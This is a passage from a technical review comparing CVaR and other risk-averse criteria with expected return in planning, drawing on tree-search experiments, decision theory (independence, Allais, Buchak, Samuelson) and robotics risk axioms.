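| Risk-Averse MCTS | 0.666 | 0.313 | 0.417 |
| Constrained tree search (C-MCTS) | 0.535 | 0.448 | 0.563 |
| Standard tree search | 0.414 | 0.573 | 0.695 |

The order is the same in the other three settings, and two reinforcement-learning methods did worse than all five.

A difference in objectives can't explain the results in this table. A limit on tail cost only rules out policies, so the best mean reward under the limit can't exceed the best mean reward without it. Standard tree search had no limit and still earned only about half as much reward as W-MCTS, so it was evidently far from maximising the mean.

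Reward and cost also hardly conflict in these results. For all seven planners in all four settings, mean reward and mean cost add up to between 0.979 and 1.002, so a planner with high mean reward also had low mean cost. Testing whether planners give up average return to improve the tail requires tasks where improving the tail lowers the average.

The limit is hard to interpret because the published costs could be averages per step or totals. Zhang and colleagues set it at 0.2 times the number of steps, which is 4 for 20 steps. If the costs are averages per step, the equivalent limit is 0.2, and even W-MCTS exceeded it, with a tail cost between 0.236 and 0.270. If they are totals, every planner was far below the limit and it had no effect.

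Zhang and colleagues cite errors in learned models as the reason for W-MCTS, but their account of the traffic tests does not make clear whether the planners searched a learned model or the simulator, so it is unclear whether the baseline had the true model. Either way, given the order of the means, the study would be weak evidence about planners that have the true model.

### A hazard that stays attractive as data accumulate

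*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, October 2026) describes a driving experiment that varied the information given to the planners and kept the task fixed. A car can reach its target by a long, safe detour or by a short route across three hazard cells. The short route has the lower expected cost but ends in a crash on about 27 per cent of drives, the rate one would get if each cell had a crash probability of 0.1.

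The planners don't have the true model. They work from a fixed set of records that covers the safe cells well and contains a set number of observations of each hazard cell. Löhr and colleagues repeated the test with different numbers of these observations and compared three planners:

- One maximises expected reward, using the observed crash frequencies as its model.
- One uses the same frequencies but minimises the CVaR of the cost.
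- One minimises CVaR against the worst crash probabilities in a credal set, which contains every value that explains the records nearly as well as the observed frequency.

The expected-reward planner took the short route however many observations it had. With more observations, the observed frequencies approach the true crash probabilities and the planner's model becomes nearly exact, but it still drives into the hazard because the short route has the higher mean reward. The experiment is therefore especially relevant to planners that have the true model.

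The CVaR planner without a credal set was unsafe only while the hazard was poorly observed. If the records contain no crash, its model gives crashes a probability of zero, so the tail that CVaR averages over contains no crashes. With a crash probability of 0.1 and five observations of each cell, the records contain no crash about one time in five. The planner with the credal set never crashed. If its set includes every crash probability at least 15 per cent as likely as the best-fitting one, then after ten observations of a cell without a crash, the set still includes a crash probability of 0.17. Across three such cells, the chance of a crash could be as high as 43 per cent.

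The design favours the credal set because all the uncertainty is about the dangerous cells. If the records had covered the hazards well and the detour poorly, the same caution could have pushed the planner towards the short route. Löhr and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger map, but they too had chosen where to leave gaps in the records.

The experiment does not include an ordinary robust planner, which would combine a credal set with expected reward. Löhr and colleagues say that such rules in general may accept a severe risk once it is known. In this task, an ordinary robust planner would probably avoid the hazard at first, then switch to the short route once enough observations had narrowed the set. Running one would show when it stops avoiding the hazard.

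The planners in the four-domain comparison by Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues had the exact model, so this comparison is still the clearest evidence that a planner with an exact model can have a low CVaR.

### Robust planners on other scores

Researchers usually test the robust planners they build on measures other than CVaR. Dam and colleagues (2025) used the Gambler's Problem, in which a player bets on repeated coin flips until reaching a target or going broke. They gave the planners a wrong model of the game and compared success rates. Foffano and colleagues (2025) measured returns after changing the environment's dynamics. Aryal and colleagues (2026) compared infra-Bayesian agents with classical ones on worst-case regret, where regret is the mean return an agent loses by not following the best policy for its environment.

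All three scores are based on average results within each environment. An expected-return planner with the true model of an environment achieves the best possible average there, so its regret is zero, and if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its success rate is the highest possible. A robust planner can therefore beat an expected-return planner on these scores only when the latter has the wrong model or hasn't finished learning. Such a result is useful, but it doesn't explain why a planner with the true model can still get poor returns in its worst runs.

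A success rate counts all failures equally, so a gambler who goes broke counts the same as one who stops just short of the target. CVaR adds no information beyond the success rate when success and failure are the only two outcomes. At α = 0.1, it is zero for every planner that succeeds at most 90 per cent of the time, and it ranks the rest in the same order as the success rate.

Mean returns under changed dynamics show whether a policy depends on one exact model, but not how widely returns vary within each environment. For example, if the shortcut's crash probability rises from 0.02 to 0.06, its mean return stays above the main road's mean of 6, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 falls from −2 to −26.

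Worst-case regret can favour the riskier choice. If the crash probability lies between 0.02 and 0.10, a driver on the shortcut loses at most 2 points of mean return compared with the better road, while a driver on the main road loses up to 2.8, when the shortcut is at its safest. The shortcut therefore has the lower worst-case regret, although a robust planner given the same range takes the main road.

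The table scores both roads in each of these ways. It counts a trip as a success if it returns at least 8.

| Score | Crash probability | Shortcut | Main road | Better road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.05 | 95% | 0% | Shortcut |
| Lowest mean return | 0.02 to 0.06 | 6.4 | 6 | Shortcut |
| Worst-case regret (lower is better) | 0.02 to 0.10 | 2 | 2.8 | Shortcut |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 0.05 | −20 | 6 | Main road |

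## When expected return is the better criterion

At a crash probability of 0.05, the shortcut is better by 1 point in expected return, while the main road is better by 26 points in CVaR at α = 0.1. Which road a driver should take depends on what the points represent and who bears the consequences of a crash. Rigter, whose thesis is largely about risk, accepts that expected return is enough for most applications.

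### Rewards that already measure utility

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described utility, a scale constructed so that the mean is the right score. Suppose an ordinary trip on the shortcut is worth 10 to a driver and a crash is worth −50. We place the main road on the same scale by finding the crash probability at which the driver has no preference between the two roads. If it is one in 15, the main road gets the shortcut's mean at that probability, which is 6, and the three values already reflect the driver's dislike of crashes.

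If rewards already reflect aversion to risk, scoring them by CVaR counts that aversion twice. Suppose a more cautious driver would accept at most one crash in 150 trips. If an ordinary trip is still worth 10 on the shortcut and 6 on the main road, a crash must be worth −590. The shortcut's mean reward is then −20, so an expected-return planner takes the main road, as the driver would want. But a test that applied CVaR at α = 0.1 to these rewards would favour the shortcut only if it led to fewer than one crash in 1,500 trips, a limit ten times stricter than the driver's.

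The usual reply is that designers seldom set rewards this way. A penalty of 50 may be a repair bill, or just a number chosen because it made the robot act as the designer wanted. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) warn in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that adjusting costs until a robot seems careful enough can turn into "cost function hacking" and lead to irrational behaviour.

A second reply is that a utility scale can't represent some reasonable caution. Expected utility theory treats aversion to financial risk as diminishing marginal utility: each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes an awkward consequence, which Rabin proved in 2000. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich they were. To be consistent, they would also have to refuse an even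 chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all.

### The independence axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory includes an axiom called independence. If you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a lottery that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise. Both lotteries give C with the same probability, so C shouldn't affect the choice.

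Ranking options by CVaR violates the independence axiom. At α = 0.5, a gamble that returns 0 with probability 0.25 and 10 otherwise has a CVaR of 5, because its worst half is split equally between 0 and 10. A certain return of 6 therefore ranks higher. Now suppose the choice is made before a fair coin toss, where heads gives 10 whatever was chosen and tails gives the chosen option. The certain option's CVaR is still 6, but the gamble's rises to 7.5, so the ranking reverses even though the coin toss changed both options in the same way.

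| Option | CVaR at α = 0.5 | CVaR with the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 with probability 0.25, otherwise 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The order reverses because the certain option's tail now consists of all the tosses that land tails. The gamble's tail includes every return of 0, but these now make up a quarter of it instead of half.

This can make information harmful. A planner that has to choose before the toss takes the gamble and scores 7.5. If it sees tails before choosing and recalculates CVaR, it takes the certain 6, and its score over both results of the toss falls to 6. Before the toss, not seeing the coin is therefore worth 1.5 points to the planner. This is another form of the time inconsistency of static CVaR, and a planner can avoid it by sticking to its original plan, a policy philosophers call resolute choice.

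Many people also violate independence. In a pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953, most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to the three sums produces both preferences. A defender of expected utility can call the preferences irrational, or count the regret of winning nothing when $1 million was available for certain as part of that outcome. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* describes a third response, taken by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which is to reject expected utility theory.

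### Weighting outcomes by rank

Quiggin in 1982, Yaari in 1987 and Buchak in 2013 developed theories in which the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. In Buchak's version, with returns sorted from worst to best and treated as utilities, the score is

$$x_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{m} r\big(P(G \ge x_j)\big)\,(x_j - x_{j-1})$$

The score starts from the worst return and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the score is the expected return. For a cautious person, r(p) is lower than p, so uncertain improvements count for less.

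CVaR is also of this form, with

$$r(p) = \max\Big\{0,\ 1 - \frac{1-p}{\alpha}\Big\}$$

For the shortcut at α = 0.1, r(0.95) is 0.5, and the score is −50 + 60 × 0.5 = −20. Buchak often uses the milder r(p) = p², which gives −50 + 60 × 0.9025 = 4.15. That is still below the main road's 6, but under this function the shortcut would be acceptable with a crash on one trip in 30, compared with one in 150 under CVaR at α = 0.1.

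Rank-dependent theories show that someone can coherently break independence because they care more about what happens in the worse cases. But Buchak's defence doesn't extend to CVaR used on its own. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains that Buchak requires r to be strictly increasing, so that improving any possible outcome improves the score. CVaR's r is zero for every probability up to 1 − α, so at α = 0.1, doubling the return of every episode outside the tail would leave the score unchanged.

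CVaR doesn't reproduce Allais's preferences either. For any α up to 0.89, the first two lotteries both have a CVaR of zero because their tails contain only outcomes that pay nothing. For higher α, CVaR never produces both preferences at once.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* lists further objections to theories that drop independence. One is that an agent who follows such a theory may turn down free information, as in the coin example. Buchak's theory has this problem too.

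### Losses that average out

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson describes offering a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but offered to take a hundred such bets. A planner maximising CVaR at α = 0.1 would make the same choices, because the CVaR is −$100 for one bet and about $2,370 for the total of a hundred.

The shortcut also looks better over a long series of trips. The table gives the CVaR of the average return per trip, assuming that crashes are independent. Using the total return would give the same ranking, because it multiplies both roads' scores by the number of trips.

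| Trips in the average | Shortcut's CVaR at α = 0.1 | Main road's CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | 6 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 6 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 6 |

The normal approximation puts the crossover at about 530 trips, and allowing for the skew in the number of crashes raises it to about 565. At α = 0.01, the crossover is at about 1,300 trips.

The length of an episode is therefore part of the criterion. A planner that applies CVaR at α = 0.1 to each trip separately takes the main road a thousand times and collects 6,000 points. Always taking the shortcut would have returned 7,000 on average, and about 6,250 on average in the worst tenth of such series. If one person or company receives the total, the cautious planner did worse even by CVaR, because it applied CVaR to each trip instead of to the total.

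Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves that under any continuous risk function r, including CVaR's, the option with the higher mean also has the higher score after enough independent repetitions. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, argues that rank-dependent theories offer no real alternative to expected utility, because every risky choice belongs to a lifetime of risky choices, and someone who plans for the whole series will act almost like an expected-utility maximiser. For example, an agent with r(p) = p² would reject one or two rounds of Samuelson's bet but accept three or more.

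Wilkinson doesn't think that repeating decisions removes the case for risk aversion. If two options have the same expected return, a risk-averse person's preference between them may never change, however often the choice is repeated. A very cautious person may need more repetitions than a lifetime allows before preferring the option with the higher expected return. One decision with enormous stakes can also outweigh thousands of small ones, and some of the most important decisions, such as whether to start a war, come up rarely.

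Samuelson thought the colleague was mistaken. If an expected-utility maximiser would refuse the bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to, they can't consistently accept the series. Ross (1999) replies in *Adding Risks* that accepting long runs of favourable bets can be consistent with expected utility. Both can be right, because someone may refuse the bet when poor and take it when richer.

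Samuelson's more useful point for planners is that adding risks differs from sharing them. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss, whereas the risk to each owner falls when more owners share the same ships. A company whose thousand cars each make one trip can expect a result close to the average, but every passenger still faces a one-in-twenty chance of a crash. The mean return therefore describes the company's position well but is a poor guide to the passengers' risk.

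Pooling also works less well when the trips share a hazard. In the earlier case, half of all days have a crash probability of 0.02 and the rest 0.08. If all the cars drive on the same day, the CVaR of a large fleet's daily average at α = 0.1 is close to 5.2, the shortcut's mean on a dangerous day. This is below the main road's 6, and adding more cars won't raise it, so the company would have to average over many days.

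### When one loss ends the sequence

The repetition argument assumes that the next trip takes place whatever happened on the last one. Suppose a crash destroys the only car. A driver who always takes the shortcut then has an expected total of at most 140 points, however many trips they planned, while a hundred trips on the main road return 600. The shortcut has the higher expected total for up to seven planned trips, and the main road does for eight or more.

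Expected return can take this into account if the episode covers the whole series. A planner with the true model of a hundred trips would take the main road until only four remained, then switch to the shortcut, because by then a crash would lose it little future reward. A planner that maximises the mean of each trip separately would take the shortcut from the start and most likely crash within 14 trips.

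So the possibility of ruin is first a reason to define the episode correctly. It becomes a reason to use CVaR if the rewards leave out what the driver loses after the last planned trip, for example when the car carries a passenger. The planner's switch to the shortcut for the last four trips makes sense when only points are at stake, but nobody would want it to take that risk with a passenger in the car.

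### Counting the outcomes above the tail

Someone who is right to worry about the tail usually cares about the other outcomes too. Suppose a new road returns 6 on one trip in ten and 20 on the rest. Its mean is 18.6, but at α = 0.1 its CVaR is 6, the same as the main road's. If the bad trips returned 5.9 instead, CVaR would rank the new road below the main road, though few people would give up more than 12 points per trip on average to gain 0.1 points on the worst tenth of trips.

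One remedy is to combine the two measures:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[G] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)$$

With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a return inside the tail gets 5.5 times its ordinary weight and a return outside it gets half. The new road now scores higher in both versions. The main road still scores higher than the original shortcut, as it does for any λ above 1/27. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.01, the score also reproduces both of Allais's preferences.

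The optimisation package mpi-sppy can optimise a weighted sum of expected return and CVaR, as described in its documentation page *Risk Management (CVaR)*. Its default level of 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05, and for rewards it averages the lower tail. Rigter and colleagues object that a weighted sum can accept a worse CVaR in exchange for a better mean. But the sum is meant to allow that trade-off, and the real difficulty is justifying the choice of λ.

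Spectral risk measures extend the idea by averaging CVaR over several levels or a continuous range. The result weights every outcome by its rank, and the weight never rises as outcomes improve. Buchak's r(p) = p², for example, gives the very worst outcomes about twice their ordinary weight, the median its ordinary weight, and the very best almost none. This avoids the abrupt change in weight at α, but the user has to choose a whole curve instead of one or two numbers.

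A limit on CVaR, like the one Zhang and colleagues used in traffic, may be easier to explain to a client. If CVaR had to be at least 5, the planner would choose the new road. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, give learning methods for this kind of problem. The methods converge to a locally optimal policy, which may not be the best overall. Rigter and colleagues point out that the limit is hard to choose, because there may be no policy that satisfies it, and even if there is one, the limit may not produce the intended degree of caution.

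Their solution is to pick the policy with the best mean among those with the highest achievable CVaR. In their example, restated in returns, the first move is unlucky with probability 0.1 and then leads to a return of −10. At α = 0.1, those episodes make up the whole tail. After a lucky first move, the planner has three actions. One can lead to a return of −20, which would lower CVaR. The other two never return less than −10, so CVaR is −10 with either. A standard CVaR planner takes the one with the better worst case, while theirs takes the one with the better mean. In their inventory problem, theirs was the more profitable of the two risk-averse planners.

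In a betting game that starts with 5 units of money, this rule raised the average final amount from about 17 to 24 at α = 0.2, while the worst fifth of games still averaged about 8. The gain came mainly from games with an early jackpot, after which the player could keep betting without risk of ending in the worst fifth. An expected-return planner averaged 42 overall but only 2.6 in the worst fifth.

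The rule is safe to adopt whenever CVaR is already the main criterion, but it still puts any gain in the tail, however small, ahead of the mean. For driving routes across Los Angeles at α = 0.02, it shortened the average journey only from 167 to 164 minutes. The expected-return planner averaged 120 minutes overall and 316 minutes in the worst 2 per cent of journeys, where the rule averaged 211. Someone who followed the rule every day would spend an extra 44 minutes per trip on average to save 105 minutes on one trip in fifty, so for most commuters the mean is the better criterion.

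### The axiomatic case in robotics

Majumdar and Pavone try to choose a risk measure from first principles. They imagine a certification agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs, and they ask what rules the size of the deposit should follow. Four of their six axioms define a coherent risk measure. Under the fifth, two robots whose costs always rise and fall together need exactly the sum of their separate deposits, because neither offsets the other's losses. Under the sixth, the deposit depends only on the probabilities of the costs.

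CVaR satisfies all six axioms. VaR fails one of the coherence axioms, and the mean with a variance penalty satisfies only the sixth. The measures that satisfy all six are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, which are the spectral measures. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) describes coherent measures as well regarded in the field for their mathematical properties and intuitive meaning.

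Like coherence alone, the six axioms rule out VaR and variance penalties but allow expected return and the worst possible outcome. Majumdar and Pavone reject the last two as general rules because knowing that a car doesn't crash on average would not reassure a passenger much, and a car designed never to crash would never drive.

Majumdar and Pavone express every cost in money, and their axioms require the deposit to double when all the costs double. A defender of expected utility would also question this assumption. It suits an insurer with large reserves, but for an owner who can survive a loss of $10,000 and not one of $20,000, the larger loss is more than twice as bad. Unlike a utility function, a measure that scales in proportion to money can't express this.

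Majumdar and Pavone themselves have doubts about two of the axioms, the rules about adding costs. These rules make sense for two robots that an owner could run separately. They are harder to interpret for a humanoid robot that has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, since it can't do one task without the other.

### Questions for choosing a criterion

- Would the people who bear the losses accept the trade-offs that the rewards imply? On the two roads, that means one crash in 15 trips in exchange for 4 extra points on each of the others. If they would, expected return is the right score. If they wouldn't, the first thing to try is a larger penalty for crashes.
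- How many independent episodes share the same budget? With a handful, the tail of a single episode matters a great deal. With hundreds or thousands, it is better to compute CVaR for the pooled total, which will often favour the policy with the higher mean.
- Does each episode happen to a different person? Patients and passengers can't average their results with one another, so the score should describe one episode even if the operator runs thousands.
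- Can one loss prevent later episodes? If so, the episode should cover the whole series, and the rewards should include whatever the loss destroys beyond it.
- How much average return would you give up for a better tail? If there is a definite amount, a weighted sum can express it. If there is a level of tail loss that nobody may exceed, a CVaR limit fits better. CVaR alone makes sense only if no improvement in ordinary runs could make up for even a slightly worse tail.
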